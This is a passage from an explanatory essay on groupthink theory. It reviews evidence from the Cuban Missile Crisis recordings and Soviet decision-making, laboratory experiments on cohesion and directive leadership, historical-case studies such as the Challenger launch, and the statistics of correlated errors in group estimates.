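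Robert Kennedy claimed to have supported the blockade against advisers who wanted war, but the recordings show him calling for an invasion on the first day and suggesting on 25 October that it might be better to "knock out their missile base" than to confront Soviet ships at sea. He also wrote that Rusk was often absent, though Rusk attended 19 of the 20 recorded meetings. He wrote that all the members spoke as equals, without a chairman, but the President ran the discussion, and Steyer and Laroche note that members addressed the President more than anyone else and that some spoke far more than others.

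The memoir had a political purpose. Stern reports that when Kenneth O'Donnell, an aide to the late President, read a draft, he said, "I thought your brother was president during the missile crisis." Robert Kennedy, who was then running for the Senate, supposedly replied, "He's not running, and I am."

One of Stern's corrections bears directly on Janis's list of procedures. Robert Kennedy had written that the President stayed away from some meetings so as not to inhibit the discussion. Stern, in *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that the President attended every session when he was in Washington. He missed the sessions of 17, 19 and 20 October because he kept up his campaign trips to hide the crisis from the press. Thompson's exchange with Acheson took place during one of these absences. But the President did not plan them as a safeguard, so they are poor evidence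 that he had learned to use one.

Historians working from the same recordings still disagree about individual members. White describes McNamara as a leader of the campaign for the blockade, while Stern calls him one of the group's most strident hawks, who on the final Saturday wanted to "really escalate this". Both descriptions fit some of what McNamara said. Steyer and Laroche report that members were more flexible than the usual division into hawks and doves suggests, which counts in the group's favour.

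### The danger that dropped out of the discussion

The sociologist David Gibson studied the recordings to see how the talk itself shaped the choice. He wanted to explain how the group settled on one option when every option had looked bad at first. The blockade, for example, could stop new missiles from arriving but could not remove those already in Cuba. If Soviet crews finished preparing those missiles during the blockade and the United States then had to attack, the missiles would be ready to fire.

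Gibson (2011), in *Avoiding catastrophe*, argues that Kennedy could choose the blockade only because this danger had dropped out of the conversation. Gibson names five ways in which that happened, which work roughly as follows:

- *omission*: nobody mentioned the danger at the point where it belonged;
- *self-censorship*: a speaker who could have raised it held back;
- *ambiguation*: speakers referred to it too vaguely for its meaning to be clear;
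- *uptake failure*: someone raised it and nobody responded;
- *narrative interdiction*: someone cut off an account of what might happen before it reached the dangerous part.

In *Talk at the Brink*, which Steyer and Laroche review, Gibson calls the general pattern "grouptalk". The members kept going over the same options, almost as if for the first time, until they could tell a story about the blockade that did not end in nuclear war. Gibson agrees with Janis that they were trying to have an open discussion, but he denies that they analysed every option systematically.

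One reply to Gibson is that members repeatedly voiced serious reservations about the blockade. Robert Kennedy said on the first evening that it would mean sinking Russian ships, and warned that it could become "a very slow death" over several months. On 20 October he described a blockade followed by an air strike if work on the sites continued. But in the passage of the minutes that White quotes, he gives only the advantage of waiting, which was that the strike would no longer come as a surprise. He does not mention that the missiles might by then be operational. The reservations members voiced therefore do not refute Gibson's claim, which concerns that particular danger.

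But silence is harder to interpret than Gibson suggests. People stop repeating a point when they have forgotten it, when they find it too painful, or when everyone in the room already knows it, and a reader of the transcript cannot always tell which.

If Gibson is right, the case poses another problem for Janis, because a more thorough discussion might have led the group to a more dangerous choice. Dwelling on the danger the missiles would pose once they were operational would have strengthened the argument for bombing them immediately.

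Gibson is less impressed by how the group ran the blockade. The members had trouble saying how stopping ships would get the missiles out, so they could not agree on which ships to stop. *Turn-Taking and Geopolitics in the Making of Decisions* (Gibson, 2012) argues that Kennedy let a Soviet tanker through mainly out of indecision, though admirers have credited him with restraint. The ship reached the blockade line before the group had decided whether to stop it, so it passed by default.

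### Did the missiles have to go?

McCauley re-examined Janis's cases and split the missile crisis into two decisions. According to Esser, McCauley thought the group agreed quickly that it needed a tough, military response and then considered carefully what form the response should take. He classed the quick agreement as groupthink and the careful choice as an example of Janis's model of how to avoid it.

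The recordings from 16 October partly support this division. When Bundy asked how much the missiles changed the strategic balance, McNamara replied, "Not at all." He later said he saw no military problem, only a domestic political one. Sorensen wrote the next day that the group generally agreed the missiles did not significantly alter the balance of power, but also that the United States could not tolerate them if others were to believe in its courage and commitments. In *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, Schwarz (2013) draws on Stern's work to argue that Kennedy risked nuclear war over a negligible military threat, when he could have offered Khrushchev a private exchange of missiles before going public.

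The exchange would have involved the Jupiters, American nuclear missiles stationed in Turkey within range of Moscow. Kennedy raised the subject by accident on the first day, when he remarked that Khrushchev's move was as if the United States had begun to put such missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddamned dangerous". Bundy answered, "Well we did it, Mr. President." Members could evidently correct the President directly, but they did not arrive at the obvious bargain until much later.

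It is less clear that groupthink explains the quick agreement. Steyer and Laroche list doing nothing among the options the group considered, so members did not overlook it entirely. McNamara recalled in 1987 that Kennedy had declared the missiles politically unacceptable from the beginning. Kennedy had also warned publicly in September that he would not allow them, and he told the ExComm that the risks would grow if he now did nothing. He looks here like a directive leader with a political motive, much as he does in Kramer's account of the Bay of Pigs. Members may have accepted his premise because they shared it, or because setting the aim was the President's job.

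Counting Janis's conditions for groupthink does not distinguish the two decisions either. In Esser's summary, McCauley found six of the eight conditions present for the quick agreement and five for the careful choice. He had also found five at the Bay of Pigs. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues confirmed Janis's classification of the missile crisis as vigilant, but they worked from published histories, before most of the recordings became available.

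Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the whole group shared a false premise, that Khrushchev had put the missiles in Cuba as part of a design on West Berlin. In her view, he was responding to the Jupiter missiles and to American covert operations against Castro. The group does seem to have thought too little about how American actions looked to Moscow. But Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official during the crisis who later interviewed Soviet participants, thought that Soviet leaders must have considered a renewed confrontation over Berlin one possible benefit. The premise was therefore probably more exaggerated than false.

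### The secret trade

On the evening of 26 October, Khrushchev wrote privately to Kennedy, offering to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* begin with the advisers confused about which letter was the real offer.

Paul Nitze of the Defense Department, Bundy and Sorensen all urged Kennedy to answer the first letter and leave Turkey aside. Robert Kennedy later took credit for this idea, although in White's reading the others had proposed it before he spoke. Thompson, whose advice had contributed so much to the blockade, was among the most persistent opponents of a trade. The President disagreed with nearly all of them. He thought most of the world would see an even exchange as "a very fair trade" and would condemn the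 United States if it went to war after refusing one.

According to Steyer and Laroche, the advisers avoided directly challenging Kennedy's authority, so no one reconciled the group's account of what Khrushchev would do with the President's own. Gibson goes further and writes that the advisers worked to exclude Kennedy from the decision he was about to make. The advisers had largely agreed among themselves while Kennedy dissented, whereas Janis worried about groups that fall in behind their leader.

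Kennedy's official reply accepted the terms of Khrushchev's first letter, as his advisers wanted. That same evening he sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove its Jupiter missiles, provided Moscow kept this secret. Stern is therefore right that Kennedy rejected almost unanimous advice to refuse the trade, although he followed that advice in his public reply.

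Kennedy settled the matter with a smaller group that included his brother, Rusk, McNamara, Bundy, Ball, Thompson and Sorensen, according to accounts of the deal from the National Security Archive and others. Most of the ExComm did not know about it, and neither did Vice President Lyndon Johnson. Kennedy also prepared an even more secret fallback. Through Rusk, he arranged for Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, to be ready to ask the UN Secretary-General to propose the trade publicly, so that Kennedy could accept it as someone else's idea. The National Security Archive quotes Rusk's later letter about the plan, which Kennedy never had to use. Janis counts planning for setbacks as a sign of vigilance, but Kennedy did this planning outside the group that Janis praised.

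The small circle then tried to conceal the deal. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts that when Khrushchev tried to confirm it in writing, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Robert Kennedy said such a document could damage his political career. Within hours of the settlement, the President told former president Harry Truman that he had rejected the demand about Turkey, according to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*. McNamara and Rusk misled Congress. The surviving participants did not fully acknowledge the deal until 1989.

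The secrecy harmed Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations. He had openly suggested a trade during the first weekend, and Schwarz describes how the White House later let the press portray him as an appeaser. Qureshi cites his treatment as proof that the administration punished dissent. The attacks came after the crisis, so they cannot explain what anyone said during it, but they would have discouraged later advisers from dissenting.

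Janis therefore wrote without knowing how the crisis had ended, and he credited the ExComm with an outcome that depended partly on a concession most of its members opposed or never heard about. The circle that approved the concession was more insulated than the full group and followed its leader more closely. Janis associated both conditions with groupthink, yet approving the concession was probably a good decision.

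### How Khrushchev's group approved the missiles

The Soviet leaders had made their own decision in the spring, in a way that resembles the Bay of Pigs decision more than the ExComm's deliberations. *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Garthoff, 1988) describes how Khrushchev first raised the idea of putting missiles in Cuba with Anastas Mikoyan, his first deputy, and then with Frol Kozlov of the party leadership, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky and Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the missile forces. Khrushchev wanted to install the missiles secretly and present Kennedy with an accomplished fact.

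Mikoyan objected that Castro would not accept the risk and that the Americans would discover the missiles before they were ready. In HistoryNet's account, he pointed out that Cuba's thin palm trees could not hide a launcher and that an American air strike on the sites would probably kill Soviet soldiers. Khrushchev responded by sending Biryuzov to Cuba to ask Castro and inspect the terrain.

The brief official notes of 21 May record Khrushchev's plan as "Carry this out secretly. Then declare it" (*Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol*, 1962, Wilson Center Digital Archive). When the Presidium, the party's top body, met again three days later, General Semyon Ivanov of the General Staff wrote on the back of a memorandum that all the members had spoken and had approved the operation "entirely and unanimously", subject to Castro's consent. Ivanov's notes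 (1962) correct Garthoff's account, based on what his sources had told him, that the full Presidium heard of the decision only after Khrushchev had made it.

Mikoyan was wrong about Castro, who agreed. Biryuzov reported that the army could hide the missiles, but Mikoyan was right to doubt it. Bunk's *Blundering on the Brink* relates that in July the general in charge of the missile division flew over the island and saw that there were not enough palm trees to hide them. Biryuzov was a poor choice to check the plan because he had been one of the few men present when Khrushchev first put it to his colleagues.

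The Soviet group also did not seriously consider stationing the missiles openly by agreement with Cuba, as the United States had done in Turkey. Bundy and McNamara later said that an open deployment would have made it much harder, perhaps impossible, for Washington to object. Soviet diplomats who knew America might have told Khrushchev this, but he did not consult them, and Dobrynin learned of the missiles from Kennedy's television address.

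Much of what historians know about Mikoyan's dissent comes from his son Sergo, who had reason to show him in a good light. But according to RussianSpaceWeb, Khrushchev's memoirs support Sergo's account, naming Mikoyan as the only colleague who dared to call the plan dangerous. The others may have agreed with Khrushchev or been unwilling to cross him, so a unanimous vote in that body is weak evidence of what its members believed.

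Mikoyan had more success in October. Khrushchev reacted angrily to the blockade and at first wanted to send his ships through it, but Sergo Mikoyan says his father talked Khrushchev out of it. Fursenko's *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962* also describes Mikoyan as almost alone in urging restraint that night. The surviving notes of the session, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, list him among the speakers but omit what he said. They show the leadership discussing the use of tactical nuclear weapons against an American landing, then turning back most of the ships still at sea.

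### The group, the leader and luck

The ExComm deserves most credit for its first five days. Kennedy began by believing he had to bomb the missile sites, and the discussion gave him another option and reasons to prefer it. It also saved him from a danger that everyone in the room underestimated. On 22 October American intelligence estimated that there were 8,000 to 10,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba. According to Garthoff's later information, there were about 42,000. An invasion of the kind Robert Kennedy first proposed would have met a far larger force than the planners expected, and the Soviet leaders were considering whether that force should use nuclear weapons. The group avoided this partly through good judgement and partly through luck, because it did not know the full danger, which was the strongest argument for its choice.

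Kennedy's judgement mattered more in the second week. *Executive Committee Meeting Excerpts, October 27, 1962*, a Macmillan textbook edition, notes that the ExComm lost influence once the crisis was public and talks had moved to private channels. Kennedy was also careful about details that could have started a war by accident. In *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out*, written for the History News Network, Stern describes how Kennedy insisted on fresh orders telling the Jupiter crews not to fire at the Soviet Union even if they were attacked. Stern believes that if Robert Kennedy had been president, the views he expressed in the meetings would almost certainly have led to nuclear war. No one can know that, but a president who simply followed his advisers on 27 October would have given Khrushchev less reason to settle. But Kennedy had also helped cause the crisis,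 through the Jupiters and the campaign against Castro.

Khrushchev had to choose restraint as well. The CWIHP Bulletin (2024), which publishes research on Cold War archives, concludes that both leaders stepped back because they felt events slipping out of control. Dobbs, a journalist who wrote a history of the crisis, considers those events more dangerous than anything either leader intended. Four Soviet submarines, each with a nuclear-capable torpedo, were near Cuba, and American warships forced three of them to the surface. The historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, quoted in Current (2023), find that Soviet troops in Cuba at least had no authority to launch nuclear missiles at the United States without an order from Moscow. But however well they deliberated, neither the ExComm nor the Presidium could supervise a submarine captain under pursuit.

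## What happened when researchers tested the theory?

Researchers tested the theory in experiments with volunteers, varying conditions such as leadership style and group cohesion, and by comparing historical cases more systematically than Janis had. Esser counted eleven laboratory studies of groupthink by 1998. The results went against Janis's claim that groupthink requires a cohesive group, but mostly supported his claim that directive leaders make it more likely.

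### The first experiment

Flowers ran the first experiment in 1977. *Why Empirical Studies of the Groupthink Model have Failed*, a student thesis by Rajakumar (2019), describes the set-up. Flowers divided 120 students from Indiana and Syracuse universities into 40 groups, each with three members and a specially trained leader. "Open" leaders withheld their opinions until the others had spoken and encouraged discussion of every proposal. "Closed" leaders stated their preference at the start, did not encourage this discussion and stressed the need to agree. To vary cohesion, Flowers formed some groups from strangers and had the leaders of the other groups recruit people they knew.

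Each group played the administrators of a school in crisis and had to decide what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Like Janis's cases, the problem was urgent, had no obviously right answer, and affected somebody's future. Each member also received some facts that the others did not have, so the experimenter could count the facts that each member left out of the discussion.

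The groups had 30 minutes, and judges who did not know the experiment's purpose then listened to the tapes. Groups with closed leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the facts. Friends and strangers hardly differed, even under closed leaders, where Flowers had expected friendship to do the most harm. Flowers concluded that Janis's theory might need revising to remove cohesion as a critical variable.

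The experiment had limits, some of which Flowers pointed out. The policymakers Janis studied had known one another much longer than these students had, and their leaders had real power over them. Flowers also did not measure whether the closed leaders' groups made worse decisions.

### Cohesion

Later researchers tried stronger ways to create close groups. Leana (1985) used 208 students and formed the cohesive groups from people who had worked together on class projects for a semester. Each group had 20 minutes to choose which employee a company should lay off, and again each member had some facts that the others lacked. The groups of strangers withheld more of these facts than the cohesive groups did, contrary to Janis's theory. Leana suggested that people who know each other well may feel safer speaking their minds.

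Two other studies had similar results. Moorhead and Montanari (1986) surveyed 45 teams of business students who had competed in a management simulation for three months. Closer teams reported less self-censorship and considered more options, but they also discouraged dissent more. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues gave some groups of three a shared label and had them discuss what they had in common. Members of these groups reported less self-censorship than members of the other groups. Both results fit Janis's concession that acceptance in a cohesive group makes people less afraid to disagree.

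The best experimental evidence for Janis comes from studies that combined cohesion with another of his conditions. These are fairer tests, since he did not claim that cohesion alone was enough to cause groupthink. Courtright (1978) asked 96 first-year students, in groups of four, how the University of Iowa should recruit new students. Courtright told some groups that their members were well matched, and told some that time was short and that they should cooperate. Groups told all three things disagreed least, but their solutions were no worse than the other groups'.

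Callaway and Esser (1984), in *Groupthink*, likewise told some groups that their members were compatible, and gave some of them guidance on how to reach a good decision. At first they found no significant effects. When they regrouped the teams by how close the members said they felt, moderately close groups made the best decisions, and very close groups without guidance tended to make the worst. The result fits the theory, but the researchers drew up these categories after their first analysis, which makes a chance finding more likely. Flowers and Leana both looked for a similar combined effect of cohesion and directive leadership, and neither found one.

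In 1994 Mullen and colleagues pooled the results of nine laboratory studies and found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions. According to Esser, their data suggested that cohesion may do harm when it rests on members' liking for one another and the group is large. Bernthal and Insko had found something similar in 1993 with 46 groups of three women. They told each group that it had done well or badly on tests of social skill and problem-solving, so that its members would be bonded by liking, by the task, by both or by neither. Groups with only the task bond scored lowest on a measure related to the illusions of invulnerability and morality.

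A more recent study also found no effect. Ritter, Pritz and colleagues (2023, *In no uncertain terms*) suspected that close groups settle too early on an option that looks good. They had groups of six choose repeatedly among four options with hidden payoffs, and paid members of some groups a three-cent bonus for each other member who made the same choice. In a card game with 18 groups and a movement game with 16, the groups found the best option whether or not they received the bonus. The researchers think the task was probably too easy to show a difference. A bonus for matching other people's choices is also very different from the pride and loyalty that Janis had in mind.

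The simple claim that close groups make worse decisions has therefore failed. Defenders of the theory reply that most experimenters never created real cohesion. Turner and colleagues point out that people matched on a bogus personality test may not see themselves as a group. This is a reasonable objection to several of the studies, but it is not enough to save the prediction. Leana's groups had worked together for a semester and Moorhead and Montanari's for three months, so they fit Janis's description better than most. In both studies, the more cohesive groups censored themselves less.

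### Directive leaders

The evidence on leaders is more consistent. In Leana's study, groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions than groups whose leaders invited participation, and they tended to accept the solution their leader had announced early on. Fodor and Smith (1982) chose leaders using a personality test and found that groups whose leaders had a strong need for power discussed fewer facts and options and showed less moral concern.

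Ahlfinger and Esser (2001), in *Testing the groupthink model*, compared the effects of the leader's behaviour and the members' personalities. Groups whose leaders promoted a solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Groups of people who tended to conform were no more prone to groupthink than others. *Groupthink in decision making* (1980), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, had already suggested that leadership might matter more to the theory than cohesion. In the teams Moorhead and Montanari studied, leaders who promoted a solution discouraged dissent, but their teams unexpectedly considered more alternatives.

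Aldag and Fuller object that some of these findings are true almost by definition. If an experimenter tells leaders to press their own view and not to encourage discussion, it is unsurprising that their groups discuss fewer alternatives. The objection applies most strongly to Flowers and Leana, who told leaders how to behave, and less to Fodor and Smith, who selected leaders by personality.

Turner and colleagues reviewed six earlier experiments and found none in which groupthink conditions had made the final decision worse, although some of the tasks may have been too crude to show a difference. The experiments support Janis's claim that a directive leader makes discussion poorer, but leave mostly unproved his claim that poorer discussion leads to worse decisions.

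Two of these studies also bear on whether people in such groups believe in the plan or just go along with it. In Leana's study, directive leaders usually got their way, but members often disagreed privately with the outcome. They complied, whereas Janis expected members to internalise the decision and come to believe in it. Flowers's results are closer to his account. Members under closed leaders shared fewer facts than members under open leaders, yet they reported feeling as free to speak and agreed with the decision to about the same extent. They may not have noticed that they were holding back. Neither experiment settles the question, but they suggest that a leader can narrow a discussion whether or not members privately agree with the result.

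### Procedures and insulation

Janis thought that groups without a settled method for making decisions were more vulnerable. The experiments by Courtright and by Callaway and Esser give this idea some support, but only among close groups. Callaway, Marriott and Esser tested written guidance again in 1985, after telling the members of their 28 groups that they were compatible, and found that it did not improve decisions. The members' personalities mattered more. Groups of dominant people, who like to argue and persuade, were less anxious, disagreed more and reached better decisions.

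A page of instructions is a weak substitute for the habit Janis described, which a group acquires through practice, so studies of real decisions may be more informative. Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, tested which of Janis's conditions were associated with faulty decision making. They found an association for a lack of impartial leadership and a lack of methodical procedures, but not for two other conditions he listed, similarity among the members and a recent failure.

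Insulation has had only one laboratory test. Moorhead and Montanari found that teams which considered themselves more isolated discussed fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis would predict. But these teams also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, which his theory would not predict. The researchers relied on the teams' own ratings of their isolation rather than isolating some teams, so they could not tell whether isolation had caused the poor results. An experimenter could easily give some groups access to an outside critic and deny it to others. Oddly, no study in Esser's review had done this, even though insulation is among the conditions that best fit the historical cases.

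### Tests of the whole model

Most experimenters tested two of Janis's conditions at a time. Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, measured all 24 variables in the model at once. As Rajakumar describes the study, 256 students in 64 groups of four worked on a case, based on a newspaper story, about executives at a nuclear energy company. They had 50 minutes and a cash incentive to do well. As in Flowers's experiment, some facts were known to only one member. Park videotaped the discussions and had the content coded.

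Park tested 23 of the model's predictions about how one variable affects another and confirmed two. Even if none of the 23 effects existed, about one would be expected to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Park found somewhat more support for the broad order of events, in which conditions lead to symptoms, symptoms to defects and defects to poor decisions. But the conditions also predicted the defects directly, which does not fit Janis's chain.

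The study is less damaging to the theory than the score of two out of 23 suggests. Park assembled the groups for the experiment, so they probably lacked the cohesion that Janis thought necessary. And 64 groups are too few to separate the effects of 24 variables unless those effects are large. Park showed that the model as a whole does not describe ordinary groups of students, but Janis had never claimed that it did.

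Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, studied working teams instead. They asked 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations to recall a crisis from the past year that had involved threat, surprise and time pressure. The employees rated how far their team had shown six of the eight symptoms, how well it had made the decision and how well it had resolved the crisis. To reduce the chance that one person's mood affected both sets of ratings, the researchers split each team in two and compared one half's ratings of the symptoms with the other half's ratings of the results.

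The symptoms fell into two clusters. The first was pressure on dissenters, rationalisation and self-censorship. Teams that reported more of these also reported poorer decision making, with a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The second was belief in the group's morality, unanimity and invulnerability. Teams that scored high on these reported better decision making and better performance, with a correlation of 0.47 for performance. Choi and Kim suggest that such beliefs raise morale and help a team carry out its plan.

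Choi and Kim also consider a simpler explanation. The employees knew how the crisis had ended, and members of a successful team would naturally remember it as capable and united. The wording of the questions makes this explanation more likely. To measure the illusion of invulnerability, Choi and Kim asked whether members had been confident of producing high-quality solutions, and to measure the illusion of unanimity, they asked whether everyone had completely agreed. A team could truthfully say yes to both without being under any illusion. The result is a good reason not to treat confidence by itself as a symptom of groupthink, but it does not show that overconfidence helps.

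Choi and Kim also found that neither the first cluster nor defective decision making was significantly related to performance. Performance was more strongly related to how actively a team dealt with people outside it, with a correlation of 0.56. Janis's model covers only how groups reach decisions, whereas these teams also had to carry theirs out.

### Comparing historical cases

Laboratory groups face no real danger, so researchers also studied the historical decisions that had inspired the theory. In 1979 Philip Tetlock analysed public statements by the leaders in five of Janis's cases. Leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues in simpler terms and praised their own side more than leaders in the other cases did, as Janis would expect. They were no harsher about their opponents, which counts against his claim that groupthink leads groups to stereotype the other side. Tetlock thought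 that public statements might not be sensitive enough to reveal such a difference.

Tetlock and colleagues made a more ambitious comparison in 1992, using Janis's seven cases and three others that he had named as likely examples of groupthink. They used a method called the Q-sort, in which a rater reads a book or article on a case and sorts a fixed set of statements about how groups work from the most to the least typical of the group, judging as the historian who wrote it would. The researchers then measure how closely that order matches the one for an ideal case of groupthink, vigilance or some other pattern. *The Group Dynamics Q-Sort in Organizational Research* (Peterson, Owens and Martorana, 1999) describes a version with 100 statements for use in organisations. Because raters sort the same statements for every case, a researcher cannot simply pick out the anecdotes that fit.

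The results confirmed Janis's division of his cases into five of groupthink and two of vigilance. Of the three new cases, only Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany fitted the groupthink pattern. The other two were President Ford's 1975 operation to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and President Carter's 1980 attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran. Both groups looked closer to vigilance than to groupthink, although both operations had disappointing results. This suggests that the raters were not just inferring a bad process from a bad outcome, since they would then have classed both cases as groupthink. However, historians writing after 1972 could have absorbed Janis's view of his best-known cases.

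Tetlock and colleagues also tested the causal chain. They found strong links from faults in the group's structure and procedures to concurrence-seeking, from concurrence-seeking to the symptoms of groupthink, and from the symptoms to defective decision making. They found only weak links from cohesion and from a stressful situation, and proposed a simpler model that left out both.

McCauley's 1989 review shows how little a few cases can reveal about causes. It compared six groupthink decisions with two good ones, counting the missile crisis once in each category. All eight groups were cohesive and faced an outside threat, so neither condition could distinguish good decisions from bad. Esser takes this as evidence that cohesion does not predict groupthink. But a condition present in every case may still be necessary, as Janis said cohesion was, and only a comparison with less cohesive groups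 could show that it isn't.

That left six conditions that varied. Aldag and Fuller counted them in 21 of 36 possible instances in the groupthink decisions (58 per cent) and 5 of 12 in the good decisions (42 per cent). The difference is small, and much of it comes from Watergate, the only case with all six. McCauley found that the best predictors were insulation, a leader who promotes a solution, and similarity among members. The other research makes the first two plausible, but Schafer and Crichlow's result casts doubt on the third.

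### The *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew. In 1989 Esser and Lindoerfer searched the presidential commission's report on the disaster for every statement that showed the presence or absence of one of Janis's conditions, symptoms or defects. They found 88 such statements, and about two in three indicated groupthink. Counting evidence on both sides was an improvement on studies that had only collected examples that supported the theory.

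There was less evidence of the conditions for groupthink than of its symptoms. According to Turner and colleagues, the statements gave some evidence of stress but little of mutual attraction, a biased leader or similar backgrounds. Aldag and Fuller note that Esser and Lindoerfer had no comparison group. Without a similar count for a successful launch, it is unclear whether two in three is unusual.

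Other researchers used the same report and reached different conclusions. Moorhead, Ference and Neck reported all eight symptoms in 1991. Esser found five in 1995. He left out the illusion of invulnerability, although he and Lindoerfer had earlier found some evidence for it. Findings also conflict on the Iran rescue attempt. Steve Smith found all eight symptoms in 1984, but Tetlock's method later pointed to vigilance.

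Researchers do not agree on who belonged to the group. Bertram Raven concluded that Nixon's circle during Watergate had no team spirit. Janis answered that Raven had counted twelve people when only five had made the crucial decisions, and that those five were close. Case studies cannot seriously test the claim about cohesion if a researcher can classify a group as cohesive by changing who counts as a member after the event.

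### Cases chosen for their failure

Aldag and Fuller's main criticism in 1993 was that most researchers had started with a notorious failure and then looked for groupthink. If researchers find a directive leader in five disasters, they still do not know how many successful groups had one too, so they cannot establish what causes failures by studying only failures.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. Aldag and Fuller cite an experiment by Guzzo and colleagues (1986) in which people inferred that a group had worked badly after learning that it had failed. Words such as "symptoms", "defects" and "victims" encourage researchers and the people who fill in their questionnaires to make the same inference.

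Careful researchers can reduce the bias, and Hensley and Griffin tried to do so in 1986. They studied the Kent State University trustees' decision to build a gymnasium annexe on part of the site where the National Guard had shot students in 1970. They required at least two examples of each condition or symptom, counted no example twice, and dropped evidence that another source disputed. They still concluded that the trustees had fallen into groupthink, but their rules could not correct for the fact that they had chosen a decision that was already notorious.

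### Is groupthink a syndrome?

Critics and defenders also disagree about how much of the model must be present for a study to confirm the theory. Aldag and Fuller apply Janis's own standard, which requires practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions and the defects. By this standard, no study they reviewed had confirmed the theory. They accept that a looser version could require only some of the symptoms, but argue that its defenders must then say which ones are peculiar to groupthink. Many sound groups believe they are right and feel some pressure to agree, so mindguards and self-censorship are better evidence of groupthink.

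Esser and Lindoerfer had already argued in 1989 that groupthink is a syndrome, so researchers can recognise it by its overall pattern without finding every symptom. Some symptoms cannot appear in some settings. For example, a group with no enemy has nobody to stereotype, and a mindguard has little to do if there is no outside information to keep out.

Defenders of the theory can fairly answer that groupthink is a syndrome, so a group need not show all eight symptoms. But if it is a syndrome, its symptoms should tend to occur together. Choi and Kim found two clusters of symptoms that pointed in opposite directions. Moorhead and Montanari reduced the eight symptoms to four factors. Esser analysed answers to a commercial questionnaire, the Groupthink Index, and found three factors, which did not match Janis's three types of symptom.

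The questionnaires may be the problem. Researchers check a scale by calculating how consistently people answer items that should measure the same thing. The result normally lies between 0 and 1, and many regard 0.7 as acceptable. Choi and Kim's six symptoms together scored 0.25. The Groupthink Index, which has five questions for each symptom, reached 0.70 overall with 284 respondents, but its scales for the separate symptoms scored between 0.02 and 0.46, and the lowest-scoring one measured practically nothing.

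Esser suggests that one reason is that several of the symptoms are private. A member knows whether he kept a doubt to himself but can only guess whether his colleagues did, and most of the questionnaire items are about colleagues. Esser recommends asking each person only about his own thoughts and behaviour, then adding up the answers. For self-censorship, at least, experimenters can avoid the problem by giving members facts and counting the ones they never mention.

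The symptoms did not cluster, but until researchers have better measures, this is weak evidence against the syndrome. The theory's defenders have no good evidence for it either.

### What nobody has tested fairly

Researchers have not yet reproduced the situation Janis described, in which a close and proud group, cut off from critics and led by someone with power over its members, faces a decision that could ruin them. Aldag and Fuller noted in 1993 that the published experiments had used only students working on simulated problems. A cabinet member who contradicts the leader may lose influence for years, whereas a student who does so in a half-hour exercise risks some awkwardness.

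Friends in a laboratory may speak up because nothing depends on their staying friends, so the experiments could underestimate the harm that cohesion does among people who need one another. The experiments could also underestimate the effect of a directive leader. Flowers's leaders had no power over the students' careers and led them for only half an hour, yet the closed leaders still heard fewer facts and proposals than the open ones. A president or chief executive who can dismiss people probably hears even fewer, though no experiment has measured by how much.

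## What else makes groups decide badly?

Janis traced bad group decisions to one motive, the members' wish to agree. Groups also go wrong in other ways, and researchers have better evidence for some of these than for groupthink. Most of these other problems can occur without a close group or pressure to agree, so they would still exist even if Janis were wrong about both.

### Shared errors

The usual argument for deciding in groups is statistical. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, explain that when people make estimates independently, some guess too high and others too low, so averaging cancels much of the error. When Francis Galton averaged the entries in a competition to guess the weight of an ox, the result was closer to the truth than the winning entry. In recent studies of skin and breast cancer diagnosis, the majority verdict of independent doctors was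 more accurate than the best single doctor.

The benefit shrinks if members make the same mistakes. Suppose that *n* people each make an estimate, that the errors all have the same variance *s*² (the average squared error, if the estimates are right on average), and that the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum is *ns*² from the individual errors plus *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

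*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If people's errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), the average of ten estimates has a tenth of a single estimate's variance. If *r* = 0.5, the average has 0.55 of a single estimate's variance, about the same as averaging 1.8 independent estimates. Enlarging the group to a hundred reduces the figure only to 0.505, equivalent to about two independent estimates, so three people with separate sources of information would do better than the hundred. Averaging does not reduce a shared bias at all. If ten estimates are all 20 per cent too low, their average is also 20 per cent too low.

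Advisers tend to make the same errors when they read the same briefings, had the same training or depend on the same agency. In October 1962 Kennedy's advisers all relied on an intelligence estimate that put the number of Soviet personnel in Cuba at a quarter of the true figure or less. This error had nothing to do with friendship or fear of the leader. None of the advisers had another source, so debating the estimate would not have corrected it.

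### Unshared information

Discussion should improve on averaging, because members can examine the reasons for an opinion instead of just counting how many people hold it. Bang and Frith report that small groups use their members' knowledge very well when they can talk without time pressure. But members can only examine the facts that somebody mentions.

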